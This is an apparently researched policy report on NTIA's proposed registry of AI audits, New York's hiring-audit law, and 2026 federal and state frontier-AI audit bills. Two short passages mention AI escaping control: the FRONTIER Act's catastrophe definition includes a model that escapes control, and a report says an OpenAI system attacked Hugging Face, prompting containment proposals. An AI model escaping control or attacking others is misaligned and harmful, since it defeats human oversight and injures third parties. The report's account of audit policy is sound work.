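# NTIA's proposed national registry of disclosable AI system audits

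## What did NTIA propose, and where did the idea come from?

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a national registry of disclosable AI system audits, which would collect the results of independent evaluations of AI systems in one place. The proposal appeared in a report on how to hold the companies that build and use AI systems accountable for the harm those systems do. The report covers the registry briefly, with one line in a list of examples, half a line in the executive summary, and two sentences of discussion. NTIA did not draft a rule or name an agency to run the registry.

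In a 2023 Federal Register notice, NTIA described itself as the President's "principal advisor" on telecommunications and information policy. It studies questions and develops positions, but it cannot require other agencies to keep a registry or companies to file with one. When NTIA writes that the government "should" do something, Congress and the other agencies are free to ignore the advice.

Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of a system's performance, or of the process behind it, "against transparent criteria". NTIA reserves the word for independent evaluations, so a company's review of its own product does not count. An audit can check only whether the maker's claims are true, or it can measure the system against broader standards, such as safety and fairness, regardless of those claims. In a well-known example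 recounted in Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the news organization ProPublica analyzed software that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

### From the request for comment to the report

NTIA began on April 13, 2023 with a request for comment, a public notice that invites anyone to answer an agency's questions. It contained 34 questions, none of them about a registry, and comments were due by June 12. The closest is question 23, on how audit results should reach different audiences and whether reporting should follow a standard format. In the same Federal Register notice, NTIA listed policies that other writers had suggested, including mandatory audits, certification of auditors, bounties for finding faults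 and shared test data, and said it particularly wanted views on those. That list doesn't include a registry of audits either.

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 were from individuals writing for themselves, and roughly 175 were from organizations or people writing in an institutional role. Within the second group, industry supplied about 48% of the comments, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%. In October 2023, while NTIA was working through the comments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and some of the recommendations in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) build on that order. Ellen P. Goodman was the report's principal author, and NTIA staff helped draft it. The web edition is dated March 27, 2024.

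The argument of the report rests on what NTIA calls the AI accountability chain, which has three links:

1. **Information.** Developers document their systems, disclose facts about them and give outsiders access.
2. **Evaluation.** Auditors and others use that information to test the systems. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
3. **Consequences.** Courts, regulators and customers act on what the evaluators found.

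NTIA calls the material in the first two links "accountability inputs". They are inputs because they achieve little by themselves. Goodman writes, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." If a company publishes the limits of its model and no court, regulator or buyer uses the information, nobody has held the company accountable.

NTIA classed the audit registry as one of these inputs and did not discuss its place in the chain further. It fits naturally between evaluation and consequences, because an auditor's findings may otherwise stay with the client who paid for them. A registry would make them available to people with the power to respond.

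### The wording

The report has eight recommendations in three groups: guidance, support and regulatory requirements. The registry falls in the last group, which makes it sound firmer than it is. It belongs to recommendation 6.3.2, under which Washington "should strengthen its capacity" to deal with AI risks and practices that cut across sectors. US agencies mostly deal with AI one sector at a time, so that the Food and Drug Administration looks at medical devices and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission at hiring. NTIA wanted "horizontal capacity" as well, meaning staff and powers that cover AI wherever it turns up. Such capacity, Goodman writes, "would be useful for creating accountability inputs such as" seven things. In shortened form, except for the third, they are:

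1. a national registry of high-risk AI deployments;
2. a national database of adverse incidents, with a platform for receiving reports;
3. "A national registry of disclosable AI system audits";
4. coordination of audit standards and auditor certifications;
5. review and certification of high-risk systems before release;
6. periodic collection of evidence for the claims that companies make about systems in use;
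7. coordination with counterpart agencies in non-adversarial countries.

The "should" in this recommendation applies to the capacity, and the registry is an example of how that capacity could be used. The executive summary is even less firm. In a single bullet, it lists keeping registries of deployments, incidents and audits as work that the cross-sectoral tasks "could include." NTIA therefore recommended building a cross-sector body of some kind and suggested the registry as one use for it, so it would be an overstatement to say simply that NTIA called for a registry.

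The summary also omits the word "disclosable", which changes the proposal. In the full list, the registry would include only audits that someone is allowed to release, but a person who read only the summary would think it included all of them. NTIA did not say how to tell whether an audit is disclosable or who would decide.

### Audits, deployments and incidents

The first three collections on the list are easy to conflate, and reporters did so at the time. FedScoop described a single registry covering deployments, incidents and audits. Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) mentioned a potential registry of high-risk deployments in describing the same group of recommendations.

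Suppose several employers use the same program to rank job applicants. The registry of deployments would show that the program is in use, and perhaps what its operators do to protect applicants' rights. The incident database would hold a report from an applicant who believes the program rejected her because of her age. The registry of audits would hold the findings of an independent evaluator who had tested the program. A system could appear in one of these without appearing in the others, since it might be publicly listed as deployed but never tested, or audited without anyone having complained about it. A list of approved auditors would be separate from the registry of audits and belongs with the certification work in the fourth item.

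The registry of audits was also the least developed of the three. For deployments, Goodman could point to Connecticut and Texas, which had passed laws requiring inventories of AI in state government, and to the federal government, which was publishing its own uses of AI online. For incidents, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, was preparing a database and had released a trial version of a companion monitor in November 2023. For audits, the same passage has no working example, only a quotation from one of the comments.

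### The comment behind the proposal

That quotation appears, oddly, in section 3.1.2, much of which concerns watermarks and labels for AI-generated images and text. Near the end, Goodman turns to incident databases and registries of AI use, and adds that a "government-maintained registry" of professional audit reports would foster additional accountability. Goodman ends the discussion in the next sentence with a warning against exposing weaknesses to attackers. Footnote 151 gives the source as page 7 of a comment by the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, 21 people from a mix of sectors who signed in a personal capacity.

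The comment, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), is dated June 12, the day of the deadline. The registry is not among the recommendations that the group summarized at the front. It comes up late, after the group has urged that evaluation results should go to a range of people, including the public. To make sure that this happens, the group wrote, policymakers "might" do one of three things:

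- require professional auditors to report their results to regulators, as in environmental auditing;
- require responses, within a set time, to the recommendations in an evaluation report;
- build a "central registry of audit reports that is publicly accessible, upon request".

NTIA took up the registry and left the other two options in the footnote. It called the registry "government-maintained" where the AI Policy and Governance Working Group had written "central", though a central registry built by policymakers would presumably be a government one. The choice of option matters more than the wording. Reporting to regulators is a duty on auditors, and a deadline for responses is a duty on whoever receives the recommendations, usually the company. A registry, as the group worded it, puts a duty only on the government that builds it. Someone would still have to require or persuade auditors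 or companies to file. The group may have taken that for granted, but neither it nor NTIA stated it in connection with the registry.

The group mentioned incident databases in a separate sentence, as a way to track harms and risks. The two ideas were combined later.

### Earlier research

The idea was at least a year older than the comment. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared AI auditing with 13 audit schemes in other fields, from nursing-home inspections to organic food labels, and asked what makes outside scrutiny work. They recorded a requirement to make audit contents public in some form in only four of the 13. They wanted AI to go further than most of those fields, with every audit ending in a report and the reports going into a database, open in summary form "either publicly or upon vetted request".

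Raji and colleagues wanted a registry to take control of audit findings away from the audited company. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, had hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products. It handled the publicity itself and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also expected a registry to put market pressure on companies to fix faults, give regulators leads, and build a body of evidence from which to write standards. They settled on summaries as a compromise between outside scrutiny and the protection of proprietary information.

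This paper is the most likely origin of the sentence that NTIA quoted. Two of its four authors, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Daniel Ho, signed the Working Group's comment, and the phrase "upon vetted request" is close to "upon request". This evidence is circumstantial, since the Working Group gave no source for its registry option. NTIA had cited the paper on a different point in the 2023 notice, but it credits only the Working Group in footnote 151.

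If this lineage is right, the proposal lost much of its force and detail. In 2022, all audit results "should" go into the database. In 2023, a registry was something policymakers "might" build, and by 2024 it was an example of what a future office could usefully do. The proposal also no longer included the summaries or the vetting of readers, unless "disclosable" was meant to cover them.

Raji and colleagues also separated the registry from incident reporting. Complaints from the public would help regulators decide which systems to audit, and the registry would hold the results. Incident reporting seems to have been the higher priority for Raji, at least in the version described in *Radical Proposal*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). That version includes a national incident reporting system, a board to oversee auditors, and access to company data for certified auditors,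 but no registry of audits.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* is a weaker precedent for the registry but has better evidence of what people in the field wanted. It surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an AI audit, and interviewed ten leading figures. About 82% of respondents thought the law should require disclosure of audit results. They disagreed about how much should be disclosed, with 42% wanting the full code, method and outcomes and 39% wanting only key metrics. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them.

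One interviewee, Liz O'Sullivan of the auditing firm Parity, came close to describing NTIA's registry when she said the best case would be to have people "publish their metrics to an external body, hopefully something in government". The paper recommended mandatory disclosure of key results but left its form open. Audits might be public, like restaurant inspections, or held in a database that only vetted people could consult on request, like the safety audits of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body.

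The survey conflicts with NTIA's version on one point. Asked how government should regulate AI audits, 73% of respondents preferred several agencies, each with its own field, and a central body to oversee AI systems was among their lowest-ranked priorities. A registry is much more limited than an oversight body, and the same respondents might well have accepted a shared database. But NTIA tied its registry to the kind of cross-sector capacity for which they had shown little enthusiasm.

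## Would publishing audits make AI companies more accountable?

The case for a registry depends on a series of steps. A company has its system audited, and the results go into the registry. Buyers and regulators use the results to compare the system with its rivals, while researchers check the auditors' methods and notice faults that recur across audits. Then a buyer chooses a competitor, a regulator opens a case, or the company fixes the fault to avoid both.

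New York City has tried most of this without a registry. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to publish summaries of bias audits of their hiring software on their own websites. There is no matching city to compare it with, but researchers and state auditors have followed the law closely enough to show where the process from audit to accountability fails.

### How Local Law 144 works

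An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audits center on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

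### Finding the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices to candidates the way a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs. They counted audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. Students who failed to find an audit report had clicked through 19 pages on average, and most of the documents students took for audit reports turned out to be something else.

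In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues struggled to find every audit published up to early November 2024, even though six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Some employers and auditors had erased the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. One report vanished before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the data.

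Different searches turned up different numbers of published audits. Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the *Cybersecurity Law Report* could find only five companies' results in September 2023, after its own search and tips from lawyers and auditors. A month earlier, Wright and colleagues had found reports from 14 employers. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, also relied on others' searches. When it reviewed 32 companies' audits, it took the companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published.

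A registry would almost completely solve this problem. Both research teams recommended one. Gerchick and colleagues wanted employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public page. That would also stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

### Checking the auditors and comparing the tools

After Gerchick and colleagues put the audits into one dataset, they could look for weaknesses across them, as supporters of a registry expect researchers to do. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the team found no published audit in which a tool had failed. Publication therefore exposes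 weak auditing if someone has the time to assemble the reports.

Comparing tools was much harder because auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues considered the case where all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *s* of the group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

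If 25 applicants of unknown sex are added to the example in which 40 of 100 women were selected, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.32, if all 25 were women who were rejected, to 0.52, if all were women who were selected. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64, well under the four-fifths line, to 1.04. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

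The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. 62% of the audits didn't identify the job the employer used the tool for. A registry with a standard form could require the job, the version of the tool and the source of the data, but it couldn't supply demographic details that applicants never gave.

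### Audits that never appear

A registry would help much less with the bigger gap, which is the audits that nobody publishes. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and one can need an audit while another using identical software does not.

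Outsiders can't tell why an employer has no audit on its website, so Wright and colleagues did not accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be withholding an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

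At least some employers seem to be withholding audits. In a companion study, auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not establish why. The city's fines for a single daily violation could reach at most $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

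The published numbers only partly fit this explanation. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall short. But in the larger, later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%. Still, companies evidently publish some unflattering results.

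A registry of audits can't list an audit that an employer has decided it doesn't need. Wright and colleagues would instead broaden the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use the score. The registry of high-risk deployments on NTIA's list might help too. If employers had to register the tools they use, anyone could compare those entries with the published audits and see which audits were missing. But this would work only if employers couldn't exempt themselves from registering their tools as easily as they now exempt themselves from the audit.

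### What the city did with the results

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, and called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of those test calls never reached the department.

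The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of the 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations in the same material where the department had found one problem. The violations are not proven, but the gap weakens the theory that publication leads to action, because a regulator had the public audits and still missed most of what another reader saw. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

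Six months before the Comptroller's findings came out, the department's commissioner more or less predicted them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job when the law passed, and had received few complaints. The low number of complaints proves little, because the hotline loses most of them and applicants can't easily know that a program rejected them.

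The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

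The department has since changed. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. If enforcement increases, the cause will be money and political will, because the information was already available.

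### When companies did respond

The best evidence that publication can change products comes from facial analysis. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and named the companies that sold them, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions with fewer errors, especially for that group. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, made more errors on darker-skinned women than the updated products did.

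The two extra companies make this better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the companies named weren't chosen at random, and they may have been improving their products anyway. More generally, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) credits early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores with contributing to advocacy that sometimes led to changes in the systems.

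*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, consultants and law firms. It concluded that only some of these audits led to the accountability that the auditors wanted. Recalls, redesigns, bans and changes of company policy were uncommon. The paper argues that an audit's outcome depends on its design, its methods and the institutions around it, and that after the measurements are finished, someone still has to take the results to people who can use them.

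Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the company from outsiders who have none. Contracted auditors get access to the system, but the company usually picks and pays them. Outsiders choose their own targets but struggle to get data. Outsiders did the facial analysis audits, running the same test on every product and publicizing the results. If companies supplied most of the audits in NTIA's registry, most would be contracted work done by different methods, as in New York. The success of the facial analysis audits is therefore weak evidence about whether publishing contracted audits would make companies more accountable.

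### Objections and replies

**Audit-washing** is the use of a weak audit to make a product look safe. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audits arranged by the company may give this kind of false assurance. There are examples from New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had kept its screening features free of "any biases", although the public version seemed to omit basic figures such as the number of applicants in each group. Even a competent audit can mislead if its scope is too narrow. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

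Publishing audits can expose bad ones to criticism, as it did here, but the criticism came more than a year late. In the meantime, a government registry that accepted every report could lend poor ones some official respectability. A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the client. Birhane and colleagues note that a government can select and pay auditors itself, but a registry alone wouldn't bring about that change to auditing.

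A registry might help attackers, as Goodman warned, and companies worry about giving away proprietary information. Raji and colleagues proposed summaries and vetting of readers in 2022, which would address much of both concerns. The New York summaries mostly consist of selection rates and ratios, which reveal almost nothing about how a tool works. Employers there had lawsuits to fear, so confidentiality can't explain much of their silence. Hiring is an easier case than security testing, however. When testers find a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, the finding itself is dangerous, and a summary vague enough to be safe may give a buyer very little information.

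Publishing audits could lead to fewer or softer ones. If an audit may end up as evidence in court, a company has a reason not to commission one, or to choose data that makes the product look good. Wright and colleagues think New York's law creates this incentive because it makes employers publish the figures a discrimination lawyer would want and offers them no protection in return. Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether that was a good result depends on whether the people who took over the screening were less biased than the software, which nobody has the data to determine.

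Lawmakers could give companies some legal credit for testing. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The law doesn't require audits. Full immunity for anyone who files would probably produce more audits, but it would also remove legal liability, one of the consequences that publication is supposed to have.

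The most serious objection seems to be that companies can disclose bias without having to fix it, a problem that a registry alone wouldn't solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says Local Law 144 "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, partly because the law required companies to reveal bias but not to stop using biased tools. Goodman made the same general point in NTIA's report. Wright and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They suspect that the law does most of its good inside companies, by forcing them to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. They would still add a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one.

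On the day NTIA published its report, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to its emphasis on regulation. In a statement in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar said American policy should help businesses hire more AI developers and engineers, and "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks, considering them more adaptable.

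Omaar's complaint was about the whole report, and it applies more to compulsory audits than to a registry. Storing existing reports costs little by comparison, and would have saved researchers the hundreds of hours they spent searching for them. But a voluntary registry might well stay nearly empty. Even in New York, where employers must publish audits unless they read the law as not applying to them, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. To fill a national registry, the government would probably have to require audits as well as collect them, and then Omaar's objection would apply in full.

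## What happened to the proposal, and what exists instead?

Nobody in the federal government seems to have taken up the registry. No agency appears to have volunteered to run it, and the audit provisions of the leading federal bill of 2026 don't mention NTIA or a registry of audits. The idea never found a prominent sponsor, though an obscure bill or a small pilot could have gone unnoticed.

Policy on audits themselves has advanced further than the registry proposal. In 2026 members of Congress proposed making audits compulsory for the companies that build the largest AI models. Illinois passed a law that does so, and California decided to register auditors. None of these measures seems to put audit results in one public place.

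### The last months of the Biden administration

NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson, said not every recommendation in the report needed legislation. He was speaking generally, but this is probably true of a voluntary registry. The Commerce Department could have opened a website and invited companies to submit their audits. It had just under ten months to do so before President Biden left office, but apparently didn't try.

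A related idea, a registry of AI deployments, got further, at least for the government's own systems. On March 28, 2024, the day after the date on NTIA's report, the White House budget office told agencies to list their uses of AI every year and to mark the ones that affect people's rights or safety. By that December they had listed more than 1,700 uses. President Trump first ordered such inventories in 2020, and his second administration kept them. An entry describes a program's purpose and may mention that the agency tested it, but it doesn't contain an independent evaluator's findings. A private company's system appears only if an agency uses it.

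The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, came a little closer to publishing audits. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published the results of their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had run before those models went on sale. But there were only two reports, both on models whose developers had volunteered for testing, so they fell far short of a registry.

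### What changed under Trump

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that some of NTIA's recommendations had built on. Three days later, he ordered a review of what agencies had done under it.

Neither step formally ended the registry proposal. NTIA's report was only advice, so there was nothing to repeal. No official seems to have rejected the registry in particular or given reasons against it. But the administration that might have built the cross-sector office NTIA had in mind is no longer in power. A later administration could revive the idea without reversing any decision.

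In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, but with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The government is evidently willing to publish evaluations, but it chooses them case by case, and there is no federal collection to which companies can submit private audits they have paid for.

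The evaluation section of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends guidelines to help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes, research into how to measure AI systems, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can share methods. It also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. This is close to NTIA's view that regulators can act on evaluations, but the plan doesn't propose a public collection of the results.

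By mid-2026, policymakers in Washington had shifted their attention to the most powerful models. Trump's June 2026 executive order is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the audit bills that followed are even narrower. NTIA, by contrast, had wanted audits of AI in every sector, including ordinary programs that rank job applicants or help diagnose patients.

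### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs). The director of CAISI would license and oversee these private bodies.

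The IVOs would audit each developer twice a year, and again whenever the director asked. They would report to the director on whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safeguards against catastrophe were good enough. DLA Piper mentions no duty to publish those reports, although developers would have to publish their safety plans. The audit requirement would expire after three years.

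The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, again for three years. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft as a whole appears never to have become a bill, but its audit provisions did.

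### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Baeza Garcia traces the bill to the June draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

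The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would require two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size.

- **Compliance audits** would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety plan. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license.
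- **IVO assessments** would apply in addition to developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed IVO would judge whether the company's plan and safeguards were adequate, at least every six months.

A company could pass a compliance audit by faithfully following a weak safety plan. The IVO assessment is meant to catch that, but its standard is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an auditor who expects enormous benefits could accept a lot of risk. "Catastrophic" covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, if they involve, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The bill would not cover a hiring program that rejects qualified women.

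An IVO assessment would set off a series of deadlines:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the IVOs.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its own website.

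The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's comment included three options, which were a registry, reports to regulators, and deadlines for responses. NTIA proposed the registry and mentioned the other two only in a footnote. The FRONTIER Act would adopt those two but not the registry.

The bill would still create something like a registry inside the Commerce Department. The Under Secretary would receive every IVO report, but the bill exempts those reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not use that law to obtain them. The Working Group had wanted a collection that the public could consult "upon request".

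### What the public would see

The bill sets a test for what a company may withhold, which NTIA's proposal did not. A company could black out parts of an IVO report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its own methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or privacy. It would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a company had removed too much, the Under Secretary would have to review the redaction. But the company would first decide what to remove, and the exemption for "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover much of what an outside expert would want to read.

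Each company would publish its audits on its own website, as employers do in New York. Having the audits scattered would be less of a problem than it is there, because Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies", and a researcher could check their websites in an afternoon. The Under Secretary would also publish a list of the large developers that had registered with the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this list the first federal registry of frontier developers. The list would show which companies should be publishing audits, though it would not contain the audits themselves. A missing audit would therefore be easy to notice, as it isn't in New York, and the fine could reach $1 million a day.

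An official registry would still help in two ways. The bill makes companies keep full copies of their audit reports for years but doesn't require them to keep old reports online, so someone would have to save the public versions to see whether a company had improved. The reports might also be hard to compare, because each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its license application, within minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the third-party audits in another proposed federal framework, published by OpenAI, relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Collecting the reports on one site wouldn't solve that, but a common reporting format, which the bill allows the Under Secretary to set, might make the differences easier to see.

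The FRONTIER Act also goes further than NTIA's registry in attaching consequences to audits. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. An IVO could lose its license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the company had ignored its warning. But the bill would shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The main check on careless auditors would therefore be the risk of losing their license, which depends on the government being willing to revoke it.

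### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. In late August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, earlier in the year. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start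 again.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors were still writing the text, and their announcement doesn't mention a collection of audits. Unlike the June draft, their bill would let states adopt stronger rules.

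### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than Congress. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also has rules on what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results, and what they publish. The coalition is an advocacy group that worked on the bill's wording, so it has a stake in the law's success. Its article doesn't mention any central collection of the audits.

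The Illinois law may give the United States its first regular audits of frontier developers, if Congress does not override it. DLA Piper thought that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could do so.

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, are easier to mistake for NTIA's proposal because one of them creates a registry. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, describes AB 1405 as setting up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Anyone who offers or performs an AI audit in the state must register first. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs.

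A hospital that looked up an auditor in California's registry would learn that the firm was registered, but not necessarily what it had found in any system it tested. The registry is closer to auditor certification, another item on NTIA's list. It could still be useful. Standards for auditors might have prevented some of the weak audits in New York, and a state with a list of all its auditors would know whom to ask for reports if it wanted to collect them. But neither law seems to require any developer to get an audit.

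Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

The table sets these measures beside NTIA's suggestion.

| Measure and status | Systems covered | Required audits | Central collection | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
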